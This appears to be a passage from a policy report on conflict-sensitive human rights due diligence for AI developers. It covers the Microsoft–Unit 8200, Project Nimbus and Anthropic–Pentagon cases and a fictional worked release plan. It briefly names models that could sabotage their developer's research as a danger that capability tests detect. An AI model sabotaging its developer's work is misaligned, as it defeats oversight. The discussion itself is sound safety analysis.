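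The companies' usage policies state what customers may not do with a model. Anthropic relies on its policy, along with research into effects on society, to address harms short of catastrophe. OpenAI's rules prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, and it can ban users or organisations that break them. These policies cover many of the abuses that the safety frameworks leave out, and they are probably more important than the frameworks for protecting most people in a conflict. But a usage policy puts the duty on the customer, and the developer acts when it detects a breach. Due diligence would have the developer consider before the sale whether the customer was likely to commit one. Breaches are also hardest to detect where the developer cannot see what the customer is doing, as on a military network, and some military customers have negotiated their own terms.

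Google's public commitment to the UN Guiding Principles goes further than a usage policy, at least on paper. Google also undergoes the Global Network Initiative's assessments, but those concern government demands for data and censorship, and a ministry that only buys access to a model makes no such demand.

### Context and capability

The basic difference is what triggers each process. A company starts or repeats due diligence when the world around its product changes, such as through a coup, a new customer or a rise in hate speech, while a developer applies its safety framework when the model or the way people can access it changes.

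Suppose a developer releases a model that stays below every threshold in its safety framework, and the model becomes popular in a peaceful country. Two years later the army seizes power. The police start using the model to translate intercepted messages and match names across stolen membership lists, and they arrest several hundred people. The model's capabilities have not changed since its release, so its test results are the same and the safety framework gives the developer no reason to act. The usage policy may forbid what the police are doing, but the developer can enforce it only if someone notices the misuse. Under the UN's approach, the coup would have triggered heightened due diligence, as would the emergency laws and attacks on journalists that often precede a coup.

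Suppose a model can guide a chemistry student in a peaceful, prosperous city through making a nerve agent. Nothing about the student or the city would raise an alarm, and a developer that ranked its markets by risk of conflict would review that city's market last. A capability test would detect the danger before anyone had access to the model. It would also detect some dangers that involve no customer, such as a model's ability to sabotage its own developer's research.

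The OECD addresses such dangers by listing weapons among the high-risk uses, recommending adversarial testing and protection of the weights, and suggesting that a developer unsure whether it can train a large model safely consider a smaller one first. But it does not say how capable a model must be before the developer should hold it back. If one risk is grave but unlikely and another is likely but minor, it advises the developer to monitor both and be ready to respond to whichever the developer considers most significant at the time. The safety frameworks are much more useful here because they describe in advance what would count as a dangerous result, although each company sets its own threshold and can change it.

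Some harms could get past both customer screening and capability thresholds. In a country close to civil war, thousands of people might each use a chatbot to write a few angry posts about a neighbouring group. None of them would stand out as a suspicious customer, and a model needs no special ability to write an angry post. A conflict analysis would at least include the growing hatred as a warning sign, but a developer that screened only its large customers would miss it. Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation would not help much either, because it concerns models that change the beliefs of the people they talk to, and these users already believe what they ask the chatbot to write.

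## What happened when cloud and AI products were used in war?

Several technology companies have tried to limit what an army does with their products, and most found it difficult. Microsoft disabled services to an Israeli intelligence unit, but the unit had apparently already moved its data. Google and Amazon reportedly promised Israel that they would never cut it off. Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the US military could use its model, and the US government then declared the company a security risk.

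### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 three news outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked company documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. In late 2021 the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won his support for a separate, customised area within Azure. The unit's own servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, and with Azure it began storing the calls of millions.

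By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of data from the Israeli military, enough for some 200 million hours of recordings. The documents do not show how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used its recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, and that the recordings were often a basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer said that when the army lacked a good enough reason to arrest someone, it looked in the recordings for an excuse. The system recorded almost everyone, and other sources said it had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks.

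The Israeli army said it complies with international law. After publication, it added that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data and never had. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that it sells cloud services to Israel's defence ministry.

People in different parts of Microsoft seem to have known different things. According to the leaked documents, Unit 8200 told the company that it planned to move up to 70 per cent of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret files. An intelligence source said executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had heard that the files were audio and that the unit had run out of space. Some of the engineers on the project had served in the unit. Microsoft replied that it had understood the work as cybersecurity, that Nadella attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes, and that it had never known of any surveillance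 of civilians.

Even if headquarters knew no more than that, it knew enough to ask questions, because the customer was the intelligence arm of an occupying army and wanted to store most of its files. In a conflict analysis, the company would have asked whom those files were about. Under the UN guidance, a company is also responsible for what it should have known.

### Two reviews

Microsoft had already investigated once, after earlier press reports and complaints from employees. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had interviewed dozens of employees, hired an outside firm, and found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI products to target or harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli ministry does on other companies' clouds.

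Neither blind spot explains why the first review missed the recordings, which were on Microsoft's own servers. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, offers a better explanation: the reviewers got the least information from the employees who knew the most.

For the second review, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling. Because Microsoft promises its customers privacy, the investigators examined only the company's own accounts, documents, emails and messages, not the ministry's files. On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including details of the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith also thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information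 that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

The privacy rule is defensible, because a cloud company that reads an army's files could also read a hospital's or a newspaper's. But Microsoft could have found the problem without breaking the rule, by examining business records it had held all along. It examined them properly only after journalists told it what to look for.

### What changed after the cut-off

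Microsoft told the ministry that it was disabling specific storage and AI services, and gave the ministry a chance to show that it had used them in line with the terms of service. The ministry kept access to Microsoft's other products. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, describe the decision as the first known case of a US technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began.

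Microsoft's cut-off of Unit 8200 probably did little for the people whose calls the unit had recorded. The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, some weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer the data to Amazon. Microsoft ended its own involvement, as due diligence requires, but had much less influence over the surveillance because the customer could go to a competitor.

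The company published its conclusions in June 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* lists five changes:

- a better review of national security contracts before Microsoft signs them;
- closer oversight of employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments;
- periodic reviews of sensitive work as circumstances change, and a fresh look at what should trigger extra due diligence in conflict-affected areas;
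- more guidance for employees on acceptable use;
- a channel through which employees can raise concerns anonymously.

The change on security clearances may matter most. A clearance can bar employees from telling their own employer what a customer is doing, so the people best placed to warn headquarters may be legally unable to. Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that the inquiry also examined whether staff in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the army after the Hamas-led attacks of October 2023. The head of the Israeli business and several other managers have left, but Microsoft's summary does not mention their departures.

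The third change is close to what was already in the UN guidance on conflict. Microsoft had a human rights programme that it describes as aligned with the UN Guiding Principles, but it is only now re-examining the programme's triggers, more than two years after a major war began in a place where it had a military customer. The five changes offer nothing to the people whose calls the unit stored.

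Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) describes a letter in which rights groups pressed Microsoft to avoid contributing to abuses. In May 2026, the digital rights group EFF, Amnesty International and others asked the company to publish its findings, suspend business tied to serious abuses and add safeguards. The June summary covers the findings in a few sentences, much less than the groups asked for.

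### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon have less freedom to act than Microsoft had, if reports of their contract are accurate. In 2021 they signed a $1.2 billion deal, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud services to Israeli public bodies. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that neither company may shut down its services in Israel or deny particular government bodies access to them. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, which cites leaked finance ministry documents, reports that the companies may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service.

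The contract also reportedly requires a company to alert Israel when it hands Israeli data to a foreign court or investigator, using a signal hidden in a payment, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*. If the company cannot legally identify the country, it pays 100,000 shekels within 24 hours, The Jerusalem Post reports.

A 2022 opinion from Israel's justice ministry, quoted by +972 Magazine, warned that French and German due diligence laws could lead to orders "to prevent or restrict services" to Israel if it emerged that suppliers were operating in the occupied territories. No French or German court has issued such an order, so the ministry may have overestimated the laws' effect.

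Both companies deny evading any legal obligation. Google has also said that its work for Israel is not aimed at "highly sensitive or classified military workloads" connected with weapons or intelligence. That statement describes the intended use, but not what Google could do if the customer used the service for something else. EFF complained that Amazon did not acknowledge its request for information.

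In November 2026, new documents obtained by the Guardian showed the Israeli army moving 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud to track Palestinians with facial recognition, as Perspektif's *İsrail’in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon’un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026) reports. *Israel Uploaded 3.5M Photos of Palestinians to Amazon Facial Recognition Tech* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) says Israel has used the technology for years to restrict Palestinians' movement. If Nimbus covers that work, Amazon could not do what Microsoft did without breaking its contract.

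A supplier that signs such terms gives up its leverage before it knows how the customer will behave, much as a developer does when it publishes a model's weights. Google and Amazon appear to have given up their leverage during the negotiations, whereas Telenor lost its leverage in Myanmar through a coup it failed to plan for.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a $200 million contract. IHRB says Anthropic's model, Claude, was reportedly the most widely deployed frontier model on the military's classified networks. It says the military also used Claude through Maven, a platform from the data company Palantir that helps identify targets.

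Anthropic and the department tried to renegotiate their terms in February 2026. The department wanted permission for "any lawful use", but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that the rules needed to keep such uses within international law did not yet exist. The government refused any restrictions. It then made Anthropic the first American company to be designated a supply-chain risk, which largely shut it out of military contracts.

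Anthropic's limits were narrow. They left the military free to use Claude to plan a strike, as long as a person made the decision, and to use it for mass surveillance of foreigners. Under the Guiding Principles, a Palestinian's or an Iranian's privacy matters as much as an American's, so the surveillance limit falls well short of what due diligence would require. IHRB points out that the military had used Claude in lethal operations before the dispute.

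Anthropic sued, with Microsoft's support, and won a temporary restraining order. The courts have since split over two parallel designations made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the company applied for a rehearing on 13 October. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026).

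### Was the government right?

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The worry is reasonable, because a commander can't depend on a system that its maker might alter or withdraw during an operation. Microsoft had shown a few months earlier that a supplier can do this to an army. Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, cited that episode as evidence that private companies can use "kill switches" on state surveillance.

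The government also has a democratic case, because Congress and the courts decide what American soldiers may do, and nobody elected the head of an AI company. In *Collaboration without over-reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) warn that states could leave it to their suppliers to make military AI lawful. If the government wrote and enforced good rules of its own, it would have less need for Anthropic's rules.

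But the security argument applies to every likely replacement for Claude, because any developer that hosts or updates a model can influence it. It is a reason to single out Anthropic only if Anthropic was more likely to interfere, and openly asking for limits in a contract is poor evidence of that. A supplier that states its limits before signing is more predictable than one that first objects during a war. The government could have let the contract lapse and bought another model. Instead, it designated Anthropic a risk, which punished the company for its terms.

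Anthropic used its leverage at the right time, before agreeing to new terms, but its customer was also its home state, which was using force abroad. Due diligence guidance barely considers this situation, because it expects a company's home state to help it avoid involvement in abuses. Other developers can now see that they may lose much more than one contract if they ask a government for limits.

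### OpenAI and the same customer

OpenAI has agreed to supply the Department of Defense with AI services, and Google also has a contract with it. The department therefore had alternatives to Claude, which weakened Anthropic's position, just as the alternative of Amazon's cloud weakened Microsoft's position.

Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) describes a revised version of OpenAI's general policy on military use that allowed some defence work, such as cybersecurity and logistics. The revised policy prohibited developing or using weapons and any large-scale surveillance "that violates legal or human rights standards". After a public backlash, OpenAI added that customers should not use its systems for autonomous weapons or to directly facilitate lethal targeting.

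On targeting, that policy is stricter than Anthropic's two limits, which allow a model to help choose targets if a person decides whether to strike. On surveillance, the comparison is less clear. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance of Americans even if it was lawful. OpenAI's rule also protects foreigners, but it applies only if someone shows that the surveillance breaks a legal or human rights standard. A government that considers its surveillance lawful will usually deny breaking the rule, and the people being watched will seldom know enough to challenge it.

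A general usage policy also protects less than a contract term, because OpenAI can rewrite the policy without the customer's consent or agree to different terms with an important customer. A Contrario ICL concludes that such guardrails are commitments a company can revise, and that the limits on military AI increasingly depend on corporate choices. The Anthropic dispute qualifies that conclusion, because a government with enough buying power can influence those choices.

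### When suppliers become targets

Supplying an army can also expose a company and its other customers to harm from the war. Earlier in 2026, Iran attacked Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates several times. *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that the centres provided a wide range of civilian services.

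Humanitarian law normally protects civilian property. A building loses that protection if its use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Even then, the attacker must weigh the expected harm to civilians. A data centre that runs an army's targeting software could lose its protection even if it also stores a hospital's patient records.

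Employees can also lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. SIPRI expects this question to become more pressing because many AI products need constant monitoring and updates during use, and some armies do not understand the systems well enough to use them without the supplier's advice. An engineer who adjusts a targeting system during an offensive is much closer to direct participation than one who wrote part of the code two years earlier. A company's due diligence should therefore cover which staff support a military customer and which civilian customers share servers with it.

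### Could a supplier be guilty of a war crime?

The International Criminal Court can try people but not companies. *Of Code and Consequence* notes that the states negotiating the court's Rome Statute rejected a proposal to include companies. Executives can still face trial. In the Zyklon B case of 1946, a British military court convicted the owner and the manager of a German firm that had supplied the gas to Auschwitz. Zyklon B was a pesticide with ordinary uses, so the case depended on whether the two men knew what the SS was doing with it. The court acquitted a technician who had no influence over the sales.

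*Contemporary accomplices* (2026), on the legal blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, examines whether providers of AI targeting systems could be liable under the Rome Statute. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes* explains that criminal responsibility extends beyond those who physically carry out a crime to those who facilitate or allow it. Aiding and abetting is the obvious charge for a supplier. Command responsibility, which covers superiors who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, fits badly because a supplier does not command the soldiers who use its product.

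Scharf and Bazzy (2026) argue in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* that AI systems that support military decisions are creating a dangerous gap in accountability. Their main examples are Lavender and Gospel, which the Israeli army used in Gaza. They reject strict liability, which would not require proof of a guilty mind, and want judges to adapt the existing rules on commanders and accessories. That seems fairer to the accused, but prosecutors would still face most of the present difficulties.

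A supplier interested only in revenue will seldom meet the Rome Statute's purpose test for accomplices. A separate provision covers contributing to a crime by a group with a common purpose, and knowledge of the group's intention can satisfy it. National courts may also apply a lower standard, as the Paris court did to Lafarge's managers.

If the facts were scattered across a company, it would be hard to prove that any one person knew them. In Microsoft's case, the journalists reported that some engineers in Israel knew the data was raw intelligence, while senior executives say they knew nothing about the calls. A prosecutor would have to find someone who understood the use and had some control over the service. A promise never to look at customers' files makes that harder, although a court might treat deliberate ignorance as a form of knowledge.

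General-purpose models also make it harder to assign responsibility. A company that sells a targeting system knows what the army will use it for, but a developer whose chatbot summarises intelligence reports, translates messages and drafts supply orders has helped with a great deal of lawful work and perhaps with one unlawful attack. An officer will normally have approved that attack, and the defence will argue that the officer would have done so without the chatbot. SIPRI still treats it as an open question when, "if ever", a company in this industry can be held accountable for violations of humanitarian law.

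### Calls for a halt

In June 2026 a group of organisations and individuals called on companies and states to stop providing AI for the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to attacking it) instead of trying to manage the risks. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop* argues that no technical or procedural fix can currently prevent the harm, and calls on companies to refuse any contract whose risks they cannot meaningfully prevent or reduce.

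At UN talks in Geneva the same week, the campaign group Privacy International proposed something similar but temporary. Its *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026) asks states to suspend the use of AI in decisions to use force, and companies to stop supplying it for that purpose, until international rules and effective safeguards exist. It also asks companies that work with armies to state what personal data they process, on what legal basis and under whose oversight. This request is directly relevant to the Microsoft case, in which the company did not know whose voices it was storing.

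The Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, Michael O'Flaherty, joined the campaign on 13 November. His *AI in conflict* (2026) declares that "the time to disarm AI is now" and warns of algorithmic profiling that turns target selection into an automated factory. The commissioner can advise and criticise European governments but cannot give orders to them or to companies.

The demand that companies refuse contracts whose risks they cannot manage is close to ordinary due diligence. A halt goes further because it rules out a whole category of use, however careful the customer is. It would spare companies the guesswork that made Microsoft's first review fail. But a company that stopped alone would lose the business to a competitor, and in the United States it might face the treatment Anthropic received for asking for much less. A halt would need the agreement of the governments buying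 these systems.

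## How would heightened due diligence work for a model release?

Before launch, a developer would list the places where its model could worsen a conflict and the customers whose use of it could do so, work out who might use it against whom, and rank the dangers. It would then decide who gets which features, when to review that decision, and what would make it withdraw.

No published standard sets out a heightened due diligence procedure for releasing frontier models. Most of the steps here adapt general recommendations for technology companies from *Conflict-Sensitive Human Rights Due Diligence for ICT Companies* (Easterday, 2022), a toolkit from BSR and JustPeace Labs. Google and Meta helped fund the toolkit. The other steps come from the OECD's guidance on AI. Combining them into a release decision is this report's own proposal, and the country, model and numbers in the worked case are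 fictional.

### Translating the steps

Easterday recommends that a company keep a list of conflict-affected areas, drawing on conflict databases, human rights reports, news and local contacts. The company should review the whole list at least quarterly and reassess volatile areas at least monthly. When a team plans a new product, it flags whether the product will reach any listed area, which prompts a quick assessment of the effects there. Dating each version of the list would let an outsider check later what the developer knew at launch.

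A developer also needs a list of customers, because an army can buy access through a company in a peaceful country. The list would cover armed forces, police, intelligence agencies, armed groups and the businesses they control in any country.

Sales figures are a poor guide to either list. Easterday warns that a company may neglect a country it doesn't regard as a market, even though people there use its free products. With AI, the mismatch between sales and risk can be extreme, since a single account could belong to an interception centre.

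**A conflict analysis for a model release describes who would use the model against whom.** Easterday's questions include whether one side uses a product more than the other, which feature makes misuse easier, and whether that use strengthens a party to the conflict. A developer could answer them in sentences that name a user, a capability, a target and a harm, such as "Military intelligence uses speech transcription to find strike organisers and arrest them." "The model could be misused" would be too vague to act on.

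**Prioritisation** ranks those sentences first by severity, and an effect on the conflict adds to severity, as in UNDP's corrected guidance. Easterday's sample table is a poor model because it puts a minor, remediable and highly likely problem in the same top tier as an extreme, irreversible one. The entries are only placeholders, but a developer that copied the table would let likelihood override severity.

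In a model release, the developer's leverage is its control over accounts, features and updates. The developer pairs each risk with a control that would reduce it. If it has no such control, that is a reason to hold back the capability. Controls can also do harm. Easterday notes that restricting access may send people to a less scrupulous supplier, and that a safety team working only in the dominant group's language leaves minorities exposed.

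Easterday suggests that a company entering a market consider what a responsible exit would require. Before launching a model, a developer would write down which events would lead it to remove a feature, drop a customer or leave a country, and how it would treat the people who depend on the service. It should also decide what conditions would allow it to lift its restrictions, because otherwise they may stay in place after the war ends.

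### Testing a model for human rights risk

Capability tests show whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Tests for human rights risk are much less developed, but *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) proposes a method based on the Guiding Principles.

Evaluators begin by choosing a real setting and the tasks through which a model could affect people's rights there. They give priority to tasks that reach many people or especially vulnerable ones. Next they design metrics, using the rate of harmful outputs to measure likelihood, a score for how bad each output is to measure scale, and differences between social groups to help measure scope. Finally they judge what the results mean for each right and whether anyone could repair the harm. They leave the question of repair until this stage because the answer depends on the people using the model. For example,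 an editor might catch a false headline, but evaluators can't tell from the headline whether there is an editor.

Raman and colleagues tried this on political news. In a September 2024 presidential debate, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. The team asked five models to write headlines for news articles from 14 outlets, varying the instruction in 12 ways.

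Of the headlines, 53.3 per cent stated that the claim was false, 28.2 per cent discredited it indirectly and 18.5 per cent did neither. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did best, leaving the claim uncorrected in 13.8 per cent of its headlines, and LLaMA 4 Maverick did worst, at 24.8 per cent. But 72.8 per cent of Claude's uncorrected headlines mentioned the immigrants' ethnicity, a higher share than for any other model.

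The team also checked whether the models changed the political slant of the original headlines. The models significantly exaggerated the slant in 3 per cent of cases and reversed it in 0.2 per cent. The team's final judgement was that the impact on the right of access to information was medium in scale, high in scope and medium in likelihood, with little chance of repair because many readers see only the headline.

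Newer models have superseded all five, so the method matters more than the scores. The trial covered only one false claim, in English, in one country. The keyword system that sorted the headlines matched human labels only about 79 per cent of the time, so small differences between models may mean little. Raman and colleagues say the metrics would need substantial adaptation for other fields.

Surveillance needs a different test from the headline study, which counted bad outputs, because a surveillance tool can do the most damage when its output is good. An accurate transcript of a dissident's phone call may endanger the dissident more than a garbled one. A developer preparing for a conflict would have to measure both how well its model performs surveillance tasks and how it fails at them.

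### What groups in Myanmar ask for

Testing also depends on knowing which tasks matter. Human Rights Myanmar's *Risks of creative AI in Myanmar* argues that technology companies have often launched products there without adequate due diligence, and that companies that do assess risks tend to consult people in richer countries. The group wants AI companies to start consulting independent experts before deployment about whether a new application could fuel serious abuses. It also wants impact assessments carried out with the affected communities.

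It also recommends that companies adopt "sunset clauses", which require them to review each AI system regularly after launch and approve it again based on fresh evidence about its effects. It says they should pause or alter any deployment in Myanmar that enables surveillance or repression. In a separate submission, Human Rights Myanmar asks governments to make heightened due diligence compulsory in conflict zones, with a published annual assessment of how a company's algorithms affect minorities and political dissent.

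A sunset clause is probably the most useful of these ideas, because it ends a service unless someone argues for continuing it.

The group's position on minority languages is less clear. It objects that AI tools serve Shan, Kachin and Rakhine speakers badly, and hopes that AI will translate between Burmese and minority languages and make health messages easier to understand. But a model that can translate these languages can also be used to translate intercepted calls. Local experts could help a developer judge this trade-off, though they may disagree with one another.

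Consulting affected people can put them in danger. Easterday advises companies to build relationships before a crisis, use trusted intermediaries and encrypted channels, and speak to both exiles and local people. A developer with a secret launch date would have to tell some outsiders about the model before release, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement.

### A worked case

Sarenia is a fictional country of 20 million people. Nine months ago its army overthrew the elected government. It now holds the capital and the lowland towns, while a resistance force holds much of the northern hills, where 3 million people speak Velari. An AI developer with no office in Sarenia has 400,000 users there. The developer's new model is much better than its last one at translating Velari, transcribing speech, matching voices to speakers, and finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

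The Myanmar military's surveillance suggests how it might use the model. Human Rights Myanmar's *Myanmar’s repressive use of AI to counter “terrorism”* (2025) reports that the military intercepts communications and combines identity, travel and phone records in one system. It attributes at least 1,657 arrests between March and May 2025 to AI-powered targeting. The group lists many of the system's AI functions only as potential, so it is uncertain how much of this depends on AI. It also says AI can detect criticism of the regime in intercepted messages even when people use coded language or sarcasm, which a keyword search would miss.

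The developer consults a Velari doctor, two exiled journalists, a digital security trainer and a researcher who studies the army. It then tests the model on 500 calls recorded by actors. The model transcribes 97 per cent of sentences correctly in Sarenian and 91 per cent in Velari. It mistranscribes 3 per cent of harmless Velari sentences as apparent threats, compared with 0.5 per cent in Sarenian. It matches the speaker to a short voice sample 88 per cent of the time.

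The team settles on four main risks.

| Risk | Who would harm whom | Worst likely harm | People harmed in a year, if it happens | Chance in the first year | Effect on the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Voice identification | Military intelligence, against organisers and Velari speakers | Torture or death | 1,500 | 60% | Arrests drive people to join the resistance |
| 2. Incitement | Pro-army groups, against Velari speakers in lowland towns | Killings and expulsions | 3,000 | 20% | Fighting could spread to peaceful towns |
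| 3. Hacking | The army's cyber unit, against journalists, lawyers and exiles | Arrest and torture | 200 | 70% | Usually small |
| 4. Mistranslation | Nobody intends harm | Mostly delay and confusion; occasionally the wrong medicine | 6,000 | 90% | Small |

Multiplying the number of people by the probability would rank mistranslation first, with an expected 5,400 people harmed, compared with 900 for voice identification, 600 for incitement and 140 for hacking. Mistranslation ranks last when severity comes first, because most of its victims lose an hour, while most victims of the other three could lose their freedom or their lives. The developer should still fix mistranslation promptly, since a warning and a few bilingual testers cost little.

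The order of the top two risks is debatable. A team that looked only at severity might put incitement first, because it could hurt more people and widen the war. Voice identification ranks first here because it is three times as likely and similarly severe. All the probabilities are guesses, and the local experts might change them.

### The decision for a hosted model

The developer keeps its service available in Sarenia because a block would cut off clinics and aid workers, and military intelligence could get around it by buying access through a company abroad. Anyone in the country can translate typed text, but an ordinary account can transcribe only ten minutes of speech a day, which is enough for a medical appointment and far too little for an interception centre.

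**Features.** The developer turns off voice matching for all ordinary accounts worldwide, because users can evade a restriction that applies to one country. A bank elsewhere that wants to verify its callers must now apply for access. The developer also limits advanced cyber tasks to vetted security teams worldwide. The sales department will object to restricting customers everywhere because of a conflict in one small country. Incitement is the hardest risk to control by restricting features, since writing a hateful post requires no special capability, so the developer hires reviewers who speak both languages and adds more around the anniversary of the coup.

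The developer does not sell the model to the army, the police, the interior ministry, the companies they control, or the phone companies that run interception for them. It also excludes the resistance force, which has executed suspected informers. Applying one test to both sides makes the policy easier to defend as impartial. The health ministry may buy text translation under a contract that forbids sharing it with other ministries.

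A cloud company in a neighbouring country resells the model, so the developer needs its help. The OECD suggests writing responsible-business requirements into sales partners' contracts, training the partners, and giving them a channel for reporting risks. In this case the reseller must refer any sale to a Sarenian public body and identify a customer within 72 hours of the developer asking.

The developer monitors use of the model for large volumes of audio, long lists of names, and groups of accounts that share a payment method. The records this creates are themselves dangerous. Human Rights Myanmar's *Protecting Myanmar’s HRDs in the digital age* (2026) warns that a single digital footprint can lead to an extrajudicial killing. The developer therefore keeps Sarenian users' conversations for only 30 days, on servers outside the country, although this makes slow, careful misuse harder to investigate.

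Permission to offer the model in Sarenia expires after six months unless a committee renews it based on new evidence. Until then, the committee meets monthly, and also within three days of a massacre, a new emergency law or the announcement of an election.

**Conditions for withdrawal.** The developer publishes most of these, but keeps back details that would help someone evade its monitoring.

- If it finds a credible link between an arrest and its transcription service, it suspends transcription in Sarenia while it investigates.
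- If more than 5 per cent of harmless Velari sentences come out as threats after an update, it turns off Velari speech.
- If the reseller fails to identify a customer in time, it loses the right to sell in Sarenia.
- If the government demands local storage of conversations or bulk access to them, the developer leaves the country.

Myanmar's 2025 cybersecurity law is a precedent for the last condition. According to Human Rights Myanmar, it requires service providers to keep user data for up to three years and to put their servers inside the country. A developer that waited for such a law before deciding would be negotiating under threat, as Telenor was.

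If the developer leaves, it gives clinics and aid groups 60 days' notice and helps them move to another service. Accounts linked to the army get no notice. The developer deletes the remaining conversations instead of transferring them to a successor. If the government's demand has a deadline shorter than 60 days, the developer closes ordinary accounts first and tries to keep the clinics connected from abroad.

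None of this would stop the army from using a competitor's model, but it might slow the army down if the alternatives handle Velari badly.

### The same model with open weights

If the developer instead plans to publish the full model for anyone to download, the list, the conflict analysis, the consultation, the tests and the ranking are still useful because they take place before release. But most of the resulting decisions would no longer work.

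| Decision | What remains after the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|
| Ten-minute limit on speech | Nothing; users set their own limits |
| Voice matching and cyber tasks off by default | Whatever the developer left out in training, until someone trains it back in |
| Excluded customers | A licence term that the army can ignore |
| Monitoring | Public reports of misuse, and the developer's own searches for it |
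| Six-month expiry | A review that can change only the next version |
| Withdrawal | Removal of the official download, but not of existing copies |

The developer should not publish the full model, because it would have no control left over voice identification, the risk it ranked first. It could publish a smaller model that translates only text, after six months of hosted use have shown how people misuse translation. Some danger would remain, because the army could transcribe calls with another tool and translate the text with the smaller model. The OECD warns that two AI systems may be harmless separately but capable of harm together.

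Publishing the smaller model would also protect some people better than hosted access does. A clinic in the hills could use it during an internet shutdown, which Human Rights Myanmar says Myanmar's army often imposes before an attack. A journalist could translate a witness's statement on a laptop without leaving a record on a company's servers. These benefits exist because the developer is no longer involved, so a developer that thought only about its own leverage would miss them.

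### Leverage before and after release

Sarenia involves three forms of release. Early staged access and installation on a government's own servers are two more, and the developer has different leverage in each of the five.

| Form of release | Leverage before release | Leverage after release |
|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Chooses each user and sets conditions for the next stage | Can question users, close accounts, remove features or stop expanding |
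| General hosted access | Chooses countries, features and limits | Can close accounts, change features or withdraw the model; excluded users may return under other names |
| Resale through a cloud partner | Can require the partner to screen, refer and report customers | Can press or cut off the partner, but may not know who the final user is and may hurt innocent customers |
| A government's own servers | Can refuse the sale, negotiate limits or supply a less capable version | Can withhold support, updates and the next model; may have no view of current use |
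| Open weights | Can delay, remove capabilities, publish a smaller model or publish nothing | Can enforce the licence against identifiable users and change the next version |

Hosted access gives a developer leverage only if it is willing to lose money. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and that it shut down party-sponsored cyberattacks aimed at misusing Claude. The decision shows that a developer can exclude customers by ownership, as the Sarenian plan requires, although it is not an example of human rights due diligence because Anthropic presented it as a defence of America's lead in AI.

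Deployments on a government's own servers are harder to classify. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic told an appeals court that once the military has deployed its models, it cannot monitor or technically control them and has no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The court still held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

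The two positions are compatible. A developer may be unable to change a copy that is already running but can still decide how the next version behaves. This gives it leverage, since an army will not want to use an ageing model for long. But using that leverage can also lose the developer the customer, as that dispute showed. A developer that sells to a government should therefore settle its limits in the contract and build any technical restrictions into the version it delivers, rather than count on a later update to fix problems after the sale.

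## Does a method built around places and customers suit a general-purpose model?

The method suits some dangers, mainly those from a government or armed group the developer can identify. The plan for Sarenia could be specific because the developer knew where the fighting was, who the parties were and which customers to refuse. But a model that hundreds of millions of people use also creates dangers in places with no war and among users the developer will never investigate.

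### Harm that crosses borders

A developer that monitored only conflict-affected areas would miss a student in a peaceful city who uses its model to make a nerve agent. The harm from such users can also cross borders. A criminal in one country can use a model to shut down a hospital in another, and a pathogen designed with a model's help would spread beyond the place where it was released.

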